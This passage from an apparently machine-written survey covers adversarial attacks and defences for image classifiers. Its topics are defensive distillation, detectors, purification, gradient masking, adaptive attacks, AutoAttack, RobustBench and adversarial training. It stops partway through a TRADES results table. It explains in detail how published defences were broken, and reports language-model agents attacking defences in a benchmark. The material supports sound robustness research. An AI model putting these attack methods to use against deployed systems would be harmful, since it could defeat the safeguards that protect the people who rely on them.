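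Defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

The change of temperature in the last step explains much of this. Suppose T is 100 and the second network learns to output 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The ratio of the first two probabilities is 18, so the logit for "cat" must exceed the others by 100 × ln 18, or about 289. At a temperature of 1, this lead is far larger than the 110 that made the computer round the cross-entropy gradient to zero in the earlier example.

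In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reversed the effect by shrinking the logits before the softmax. With two other minor changes, a standard attack then produced a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images. The attack changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 out of 784. They concluded that a distilled network was no more resistant to such attacks than an unprotected one.

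The following month, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that work directly on the logits and succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. They also broke the defence by transferring adversarial examples that another network misclassified with high confidence. Transfer doesn't use the distilled network's gradients, so its success shows that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples.

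Papernot and McDaniel later revised the method to avoid the masking. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), they still considered its main advantage to be that the defender doesn't have to generate adversarial examples. This reduces the computation needed for training but isn't evidence of robustness.

### Detectors

Several groups found it too hard to classify adversarial examples correctly, so they tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, some looked for statistical differences between natural and altered images, and some blurred the input.

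Six of the ten detectors tested were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Two detectors that learn from examples show how large the difference can be. The first adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class digit classifier. The second is a separate network that classifies images as natural or adversarial. On MNIST, the first caught 98.5% and the second 98% of adversarial examples made without taking the detectors into account. Their inventors had made no claims about CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of adversarial examples meant also rejecting 40% of ordinary images, a rate few applications could tolerate.

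An attacker who knows about the eleventh class can attack the whole classifier and aim for one of the other ten. This worked every time, and the average ℓ2 length of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. For the separate detector, Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single function. It keeps the classifier's ten logits and adds an eleventh:

(detector's score + 1) × the highest of the ten logits.

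The attacker can treat the classifier and detector as one classifier with eleven classes, where the eleventh means "adversarial", and run the usual attack on it. A positive detector score means that the detector judges the image adversarial. If the highest of the original ten logits is 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 12, so the combined classifier outputs "adversarial". If the score is −0.5, the eleventh logit is 4, so the combined classifier gives the original classifier's answer. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average perturbation length of 2.31.

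Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much stronger than it is. Suppose an attacker adds a score for how badly the image fools the classifier to a score for how natural the detector rates it. An image that scores 10 and −3 gets a total of 7, while one that scores 1 and 1 gets only 2. The attack therefore selects the first image, which the detector rejects, although the second would have fooled both networks.

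*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of detectors were not much harder to fool than their individual parts. It describes successful attacks on a group of detectors used together and on feature squeezing, which compares a network's outputs before and after simplifying the image.

### Cleaning the image before classification

Purification tries to remove the adversarial change before the classifier sees the image. PixelDefend, an early version, used a generative model, a network trained on what natural images look like, to find the most probable image close to the input. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. It dismissed an attack on the complete system on the grounds that the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the generative model,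 and reduced accuracy to 9%.

Nie and co-workers proposed DiffPure in 2022. It adds enough random noise to the input to obscure the adversarial change but not the object, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of generator that turns noise into images step by step. An attacker who wants the gradient has to compute it through many passes of a large network, with different random noise each time. This combines two of the three forms of masking, and legitimate tests of the defence also need a lot of computation as a result. Later evaluations with better gradients and more averaging found considerably lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported.

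Part of the problem was faulty software. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, reports that Kassis and co-workers found incorrect gradient calculations in programs for diffusion-based purification. They wrote a tool, DiffBreak, that differentiates through the purification process correctly. An evaluator who ran a standard attack using the faulty programs could still have overestimated the defence's robustness.

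Some purifiers are more robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress and rebuild images. One compression model, Hyperprior, withstood attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and against BPDA with a trained network as the stand-in. Models that rebuild more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. For one of these models, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or close to it, which suggests that masking was not the main reason for its robustness. At 16 levels, though, the stand-in sometimes gave a stronger attack than the true gradients, so there was some masking.

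### Warning signs

A tester can often recognise masking from results that would be impossible if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. The longer attack is probably getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. It could replace any image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero.
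- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack left it at 80%.

Masking can also arise in networks that were not designed as defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes tests of classifiers for marks on paper ballots. A ResNet-20, a common small network, kept 16% accuracy under one iterative attack even when every pixel could take any value. On one version of the data, the single-step FGSM reduced accuracy to zero, while PGD and the other iterative attacks did not. The cross-entropy loss was at least partly responsible, and the researchers refined the attack instead of concluding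 that the network was robust.

None of these signs is conclusive, and Athalye and colleagues warn that they may miss some cases. The absence of these signs is even weaker evidence that a defence does not mask gradients, since every attack in a test may fail for the same reason.

### Adaptive tests that did not adapt enough

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the newer defences were any better. They attacked thirteen from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one. Most ended up no more robust than a baseline model. The researchers behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind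 the thirteenth didn't reply.

The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. Other papers used a loss that could be high even when the attack had failed, or attacked the wrong part of a complicated system. Several combined their defence with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training alone would have given, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

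One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, a layer with values 5.1, 5.0 and 0.3 outputs (5.1, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 5.2, the output becomes (0, 5.2, 0). The gradient at the first image does not reflect this jump. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only scores or labels sometimes worked better than attacks using gradients against defences with losses that are hard to differentiate.

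All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined failed, but they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. They also allow that some of the ideas might improve robustness in another form. But independent reviewers had accepted all thirteen papers, so peer review was not catching weak evaluations.

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a network that processes an image at several resolutions, with noise added, and combines predictions from many of its layers. Attacks on the network produced patterns resembling the target class, so its gradients looked meaningful to people. A re-evaluation later that year found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques removed most of the claimed robustness, which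 shows that gradients can look meaningful to a person without being useful to an attacker.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) is an example of how defences are now evaluated. It describes a defence that distorts the scores an attacker sees in a consistent direction. Averaging over many queries removes random noise but not a consistent bias, so the scores continue to mislead the attacker. The paper reports the defence's worse result against two adaptive attacks, and by that measure it did better than two earlier defences. But both attacks come from earlier work. One averages over randomness that this defence barely relies on, and the other reverses direction when progress stalls. An attack that estimates the bias and corrects for it would be a harder test.

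### A test with no fixed standard

As that suggestion illustrates, defenders can fairly complain that a critic can always propose another adaptive attack and that there is no rule for how many are enough. Tramèr and colleagues themselves say that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning for each defence. Eight years after the ICLR study, *Auto-ART* still finds no single procedure that covers deterministic defences, random defences and newer kinds of system. Results from different papers are hard to compare when one team spent a week on its attack and another spent three months.

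Critics answer that the standard follows from the claim of robustness itself, which also covers changes to the input that future attacks will find. One successful attack therefore refutes the claim, however many others have failed, and failed attacks can't prove it. Athalye and colleagues also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that only slows each attack from one second to ten hasn't made the network more robust.

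The critics have the stronger argument, but it leaves readers unable to tell how far to trust a defence that has not been broken. Scionis and colleagues note that high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. A fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack makes results comparable, but it can't adapt to a new defence.

Rando and co-workers expect the difficulty to grow. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), they argue that progress was slow even on small changes to images, where the goal was clear and anyone could check whether an attack worked. Attacks on large language models are less clearly defined and harder to prevent or measure. Without a norm and a budget, researchers can disagree about whether an attack has succeeded.

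### Can language models break defences?

If a program could design adaptive attacks, defenders could test their defences rigorously before publication. AutoAdvExBench measures how close language models are to designing such attacks. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run, even after several hours of work on each defence, and kept 51 implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 defences from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyse.

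The language model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the usual budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. This is a less demanding standard than that for a published break, and Carlini and colleagues caution that a success doesn't settle whether the defence is sound, because they may have run the defence with poor settings.

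Their agent, a language model that can write and run programs, worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got this far on the 51 real defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| run the defence on an image | 31 |
| make it differentiable | 22 |
| run a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| run a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Attacks on 20 defences failed at the first stage, for reasons that have more to do with software than with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't contain. The failures at later stages are more relevant to adaptive attacks. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the correct fix. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that added up the pixel values.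 Giving the agent a published attack on the same defence to read didn't help much.

The newest scores are in the conference version of July 2025, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report results for later models:

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

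The two Claude models are almost equal on the course exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences, so tidy exercises seem a poor guide to what a model can do with research code. The scores are over a year old, and language models have become much better at programming since. A current model would probably solve many of the software problems, but that wouldn't show whether it can recognise a masked gradient and design a way around it.

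## How robust accuracy is measured

A published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value and depends on the attacks as well as the classifier, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both ran the same attacks equally hard. For images, most researchers now run the AutoAttack suite and compare results on the public leaderboard RobustBench.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many overestimates on the need to tune attacks by hand for every defence, and on papers that ran PGD or something weaker and nothing else. AutoAttack combines four attacks with settings that never change:

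1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with the DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, also in nine runs of 100 steps for nine classes.
4. Square Attack, the random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The DLR and FAB runs target particular classes, but any wrong answer counts as a success. Targeting the classes in turn finds errors that an untargeted attack misses. On one network, this lowered accuracy under the DLR attack from 48.41% to 35.93%.

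Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. If the first attack breaks 300 of them, the second runs on the remaining 600. If the later attacks break 40, 5 and 1, then 554 images remain, and the robust accuracy is 55.4%. The order of the attacks affects how much computation is needed but, apart from random variation, not the result. Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack used about 195 passes per image on a network that failed on every image, and 7,566 on one that kept 77.1% accuracy.

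Croce and Hein chose four very different attacks because any one of them can fail badly. The table gives the accuracy under each attack of four CIFAR-10 networks: the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one trained with a variant called bilateral adversarial training, a 2020 defence by Pang and co-workers, and k-Winners-Take-All, which masks gradients on purpose.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
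|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Bilateral training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Pang and co-workers | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%, while the gradient-free attack lowered it the most. On the bilateral network, the four attacks together lowered accuracy more than any one of them did, because they succeeded on different images.

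For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than thirty for 8 of those. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the paper's, which came from PGD with 180 restarts.

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On the k-Winners-Take-All defence, running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

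### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built the leaderboard around AutoAttack, together with a library of robust networks that anyone can download. It has tracks for two norms and for common corruptions, such as fog, where there is no attacker and the score is the average accuracy over many kinds and strengths of corruption. CIFAR-100 is a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. When the paper described the leaderboard, it had these entries:

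| Track | Dataset and budget | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 14 |
| ℓ∞ | ImageNet, 4/255 | 6 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 18 |
| Common corruptions | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 15, 4, 7 |

RobustBench accepts a network only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it runs no optimisation loop to produce that output. These restrictions roughly match the three forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test works reliably on networks outside these limits, but concede that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. The restrictions exclude any purifier that adds random noise, such as DiffPure, regardless of how well it works.

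The leaderboard's organisers repeat each evaluation themselves, and mark an entry as unverified if they don't have the trained network. One column shows the accuracy under AutoAttack, and another shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the best CIFAR-10 network in the paper, these were 66.58% and 66.56%. The software also warns of possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. At the time, only k-Winners-Take-All had triggered this warning, and its listed accuracy of 7.40% came from the adaptive test that followed.

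The entries also list clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinarily trained networks to the comparison to show how much lower the robust networks' clean accuracy is.

### Accuracy at every budget

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about x. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images with d(x) > ε, and plotting it against ε gives a robustness curve. A score at one budget is a single point on this curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves so that an analysis would not depend on one chosen threshold. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used them to argue that single-budget scores miss properties needed for a reliable comparison.

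A score at a single perturbation budget does little to distinguish networks once it is near zero. On an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinary networks to below 10%, so it used weaker attacks to tell them apart. A curve of accuracy against budget could separate them at smaller budgets without weakening the attack.

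Two networks' curves can also cross, so their ranking can change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

These shifts are less alarming than they sound because many defences have nearly equal scores and each test used 1,000 images, so a difference of a few tenths of a point can move a network several places. Scionis and colleagues also saw only one pair of ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget, so most of the reordering on ImageNet probably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more. The ℓ2 ranking on CIFAR-10 gives more reason for distrust.

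### The attack frontier and the Defence Optimality Index

Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a large network, so Scionis and colleagues take the smallest change that any attack in their pool finds for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Here are invented results for two models, two images and two attacks, in brightness levels:

| Model and image | Attack P | Attack Q | Frontier |
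|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, image 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Model A, image 2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Model B, image 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Model B, image 2 | 12 | 15 | 12 |

At a budget of 5 levels, A still classifies both images correctly under attack, and B only one. At 8 levels, A misclassifies both and B still classifies one correctly, so the curves cross. If only attack P had been used, A's robust accuracy at 8 levels would have appeared to be 50%, because P needs 9 levels to make A misclassify image 2.

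To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues also define a defence frontier, which takes the largest of the models' distances for each image. In the example these are 6 and 12. The Defence Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

The area under a curve equals the average distance, which is 6.5 for A, 8 for B and 9 for the frontier. A's index is therefore 6.5/9, or 0.72, and B's is 8/9, or 0.89.

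Both frontiers depend on the attacks in the pool. If a new attack broke B's second image at 8 levels, B's average would fall to 6 and the defence frontier's to 7. A would then score 0.93 and B 0.86, reversing their order. Adding a stronger model to the pool would lower the existing scores but leave their order unchanged, because all models share the same denominator.

The index avoids choosing one budget by giving all budgets equal weight, which is also a choice. In the example, model B has the higher index because one image withstands changes of 12 levels, which doesn't help someone who cares about changes of 5. The same happens with real networks. One CIFAR-10 defence had lower robust accuracy than another at the usual ℓ2 budget (58.9% against 70.3%) but a higher index (60.4% against 59.5%). Scionis and colleagues themselves advise choosing between two defences by the part of the curve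 that matters for the application.

### From a score to safety in use

To conclude that a classifier is safe to use because it is reported to be robust at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, a company must assume that the norm covers the changes an attacker would make, the budget is right, the test images resemble those the classifier will see in use, no stronger attack would succeed, and the system needs only a single correct label.

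The norm is the weakest of these assumptions. Scionis and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 network under norms that it had not met in training:

| Norm used in training | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The networks in the first two rows are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and come from the same team. The one trained under ℓ∞ keeps most of its accuracy under ℓ2 and almost none under ℓ1. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move twelve pixel values across their whole range, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids any large change to a single value. The network with the highest ℓ∞ index was also weak under ℓ1, with 7.8% accuracy compared with 66.7% under ℓ∞. Training under several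 norms at once gave more even results but a lower ℓ∞ score.

Image changes that involve no attacker can also lower accuracy. In an example from the project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of images correctly in the heaviest simulated fog, while three ℓ∞-robust networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the corruptions.

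The budget of 8/255 excludes attacks such as stickers on a stop sign, yet it is large enough for an attack to change what some small pictures show. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 examine the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, and judged 727 of them invalid. In some, the labelled object was no longer visible, and in others the attack had added something that looked like another class. Leaving those images out would raise the network's score from 73.71% to about 79%. That correction is generous, because a different change to the same image might have fooled the network without altering what the picture shows.

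*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is unrealistic at this budget because its changes are so large that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke had also seemed effective against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

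Scores depend heavily on the dataset. One method that starts from a pre-trained network scored 54.92% on CIFAR-10 and 28.42% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget. The paper on detectability also found that AutoAttack, unlike other attacks, becomes less effective as image resolution rises, so a high score on high-resolution images may be partly due to a weaker test. Even within CIFAR-10, accuracy varies widely between classes, which the average does not show. Croce and colleagues found that ℓ∞-robust networks do particularly badly on deer.

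AutoAttack is hard to improve on under ℓ∞ for ordinary robust networks. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the 12,000-pass ensembles of Scionis and colleagues were on average 0.2 points worse than AutoAttack. Under ℓ2 they were 1.5 points better on average, and they lowered one ImageNet network's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Robust accuracy under a weak attack may not show how much further a stronger one will lower it. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attacked 42 networks with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD. The share of images that survived 10 steps had almost no correlation (−0.006) with the further loss at 200, but another measurement from the same 10 steps did predict that loss (0.811).

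Robust accuracy measures only whether the top label is right, not how confident the network is, although another part of a system may act on that confidence. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust networks are underconfident. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Rescaling the scores narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Many of these networks are also worse at recognising images that belong to none of their classes. If a system outputs several labels, someone has to decide which wrong labels count as a failure before robust accuracy can be measured.

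### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Croce and colleagues accept much of this. They call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee that a real system is safe. Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets on the same grounds.

The test is also worth keeping because further attacks can only lower the score, so a bad result is conclusive. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. After 4,000 passes, one network's ℓ∞ curve was already entirely below another network's curve after 12,000, so they could reject the first network without running the remaining 8,000 passes.

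## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples that are regenerated against its current weights as it learns. The two defences in the ICLR study that did not rely on gradient masking both used it, and so did the networks that lead RobustBench. It adds no computation at prediction time, but training takes several times as much computation, and clean accuracy usually falls.

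### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum covers every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss for an image were below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class would keep more than half of the probability under every permitted change. But training uses PGD's estimate of the worst-case loss, which may be too low, so an estimate below ln 2 does not guarantee this.

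One training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random start. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 brightness levels within a budget of 8.
3. Keep the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower it.

The next batch gets new adversarial examples because the old ones were made for weights that have since changed. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, supports the third part. Under its conditions, the gradient of the ordinary loss at an exact worst case is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. These conditions don't quite hold here, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and common networks are not differentiable everywhere. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

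A classifier with two inputs shows how an adversarial training update differs from an ordinary one. Suppose its weights are (1, 10), a positive score means "cat", and a cat picture has inputs (0.5, 0.05), which give a score of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.1 changes them to (0.4, −0.05), and the score falls to −0.1. For a cat, a gradient step adds a positive multiple of the inputs to the weights. A step on the clean picture therefore raises both weights, while a step on the altered picture raises the first and lowers the second, so the classifier comes to rely less on the input whose sign the attacker can flip.

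A network also needs more capacity to be robust than to be accurate. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Their main CIFAR-10 network was ten times wider than the standard design they started from.

### Training with a single attack step

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight forward and backward passes per batch, seven for the attack and one for the weight update, while ordinary training takes one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with ten attack steps, now the usual number, takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took about 80 hours to train.

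Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, cut the attack to a single FGSM step from a random start, clipping the result to the budget. They also borrowed fast-training techniques, such as a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. The table compares their method with PGD training and with "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights. All rows use the fast-training techniques, and the test attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts at a budget of 8 levels.

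| Training attack on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step of 8 levels from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| one step of 8 levels from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| one step of 10 levels from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| one step of 16 levels from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| "free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
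| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training. This holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but PGD training with the same fast techniques did 4.6 percentage points better than the best single-step version. The single-step method does save time, which matters more on large datasets. On ImageNet, it reached 43% accuracy at a budget of 2 levels in 12 hours, while free training had needed 50 hours for the same result.

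### The collapse against PGD

Two of the single-step networks in the table have good clean accuracy but misclassify every image under PGD. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes robust to the single-step attack used in training but not to PGD. This amounts to gradient masking learnt in training, and neither clean accuracy nor a test with FGSM would reveal it.

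The collapse may depend on how often a step takes a pixel value to the edge of the budget. After a random start between −8 and 8 levels, a step of 10 does so in about 62% of cases and leaves the value inside the budget in the rest. A step of 16 after a random start and a step of 8 from the clean image, the two settings that collapsed, always reach the edge. Wong and colleagues concluded that the network overfits to the narrow set of changes at the edge.

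*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this. It tested whether variety matters by using a modified form of PGD training, which did as well as the usual form (50.64% against 50.48%). The paper argues that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and the linear approximation behind a single step is more accurate over a short distance. If so, a random start should fail once the budget is large enough, and the paper reports that it does.

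Long training has the same effect. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. Stopping early is a poor remedy. Wong and colleagues tried it with attacks that started from the clean image, stopping training before the collapse. The network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD and only 71.14% on clean images.

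*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists later remedies. One penalises differences between the gradients at the clean and the altered image, which keeps the loss close to linear. Another adds more noise and omits the clipping. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) found that the collapse coincides with a rise in "abnormal" training examples, on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them and would explain why the collapse is so sudden. In one run at a budget of 16 levels, the collapse came in the ninth pass through the data. Suppressing the abnormal examples prevented it.

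### Robust overfitting

PGD training can cause a slower form of overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout. It peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training, and then declined even though the loss on the training images continued to fall. The accuracy of ordinary networks seldom declines this way, and researchers usually train them for as long as is practical.

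| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best accuracy under PGD | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, several ways of altering the training images, and smoother learning-rate schedules. None of these did better than keeping the version of the network that performed best during training. Only training with additional unlabelled images sometimes did better, and its results fluctuated widely.

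The finding by Rice and colleagues also cast doubt on several years of progress. With early stopping, plain PGD training had 43.2% robust error, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which was then considered a clear improvement. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Papers had often compared a new method at its best point in training with an older one at the end of training. Rice and colleagues chose the best point by accuracy on the test set, so their best figures slightly understate the error. Later researchers have held back some training images to make this choice.

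### TRADES

TRADES remains a standard objective for robust training, and many of the best results use it. Zhang and co-workers introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), starting from a division of robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can change the answer. If a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and an attacker can change the answer on another 350, natural error is 10%, boundary error is 35%, and robust accuracy is the remaining 55%.

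The training objective has one term for each part. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), slightly simplified, it is to minimise the average of

L(x, y) + β · max KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

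KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

which is zero when the two lists are equal and grows as they differ. The attack in each training step maximises this divergence instead of the loss.

In the earlier cat picture, the clean probabilities were 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and a small change moved them to 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11. The clean loss is 0.42 and the divergence is 0.16, so with β = 5 the total is about 1.20. PGD training would use only the loss on the altered picture, 0.91. The divergence doesn't depend on the correct label, so it penalises an unstable answer even if the original answer was wrong. With β = 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. A very large β favours a network that is stable but useless because it gives the same probabilities for every image.

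A larger β should therefore raise robust accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied it on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
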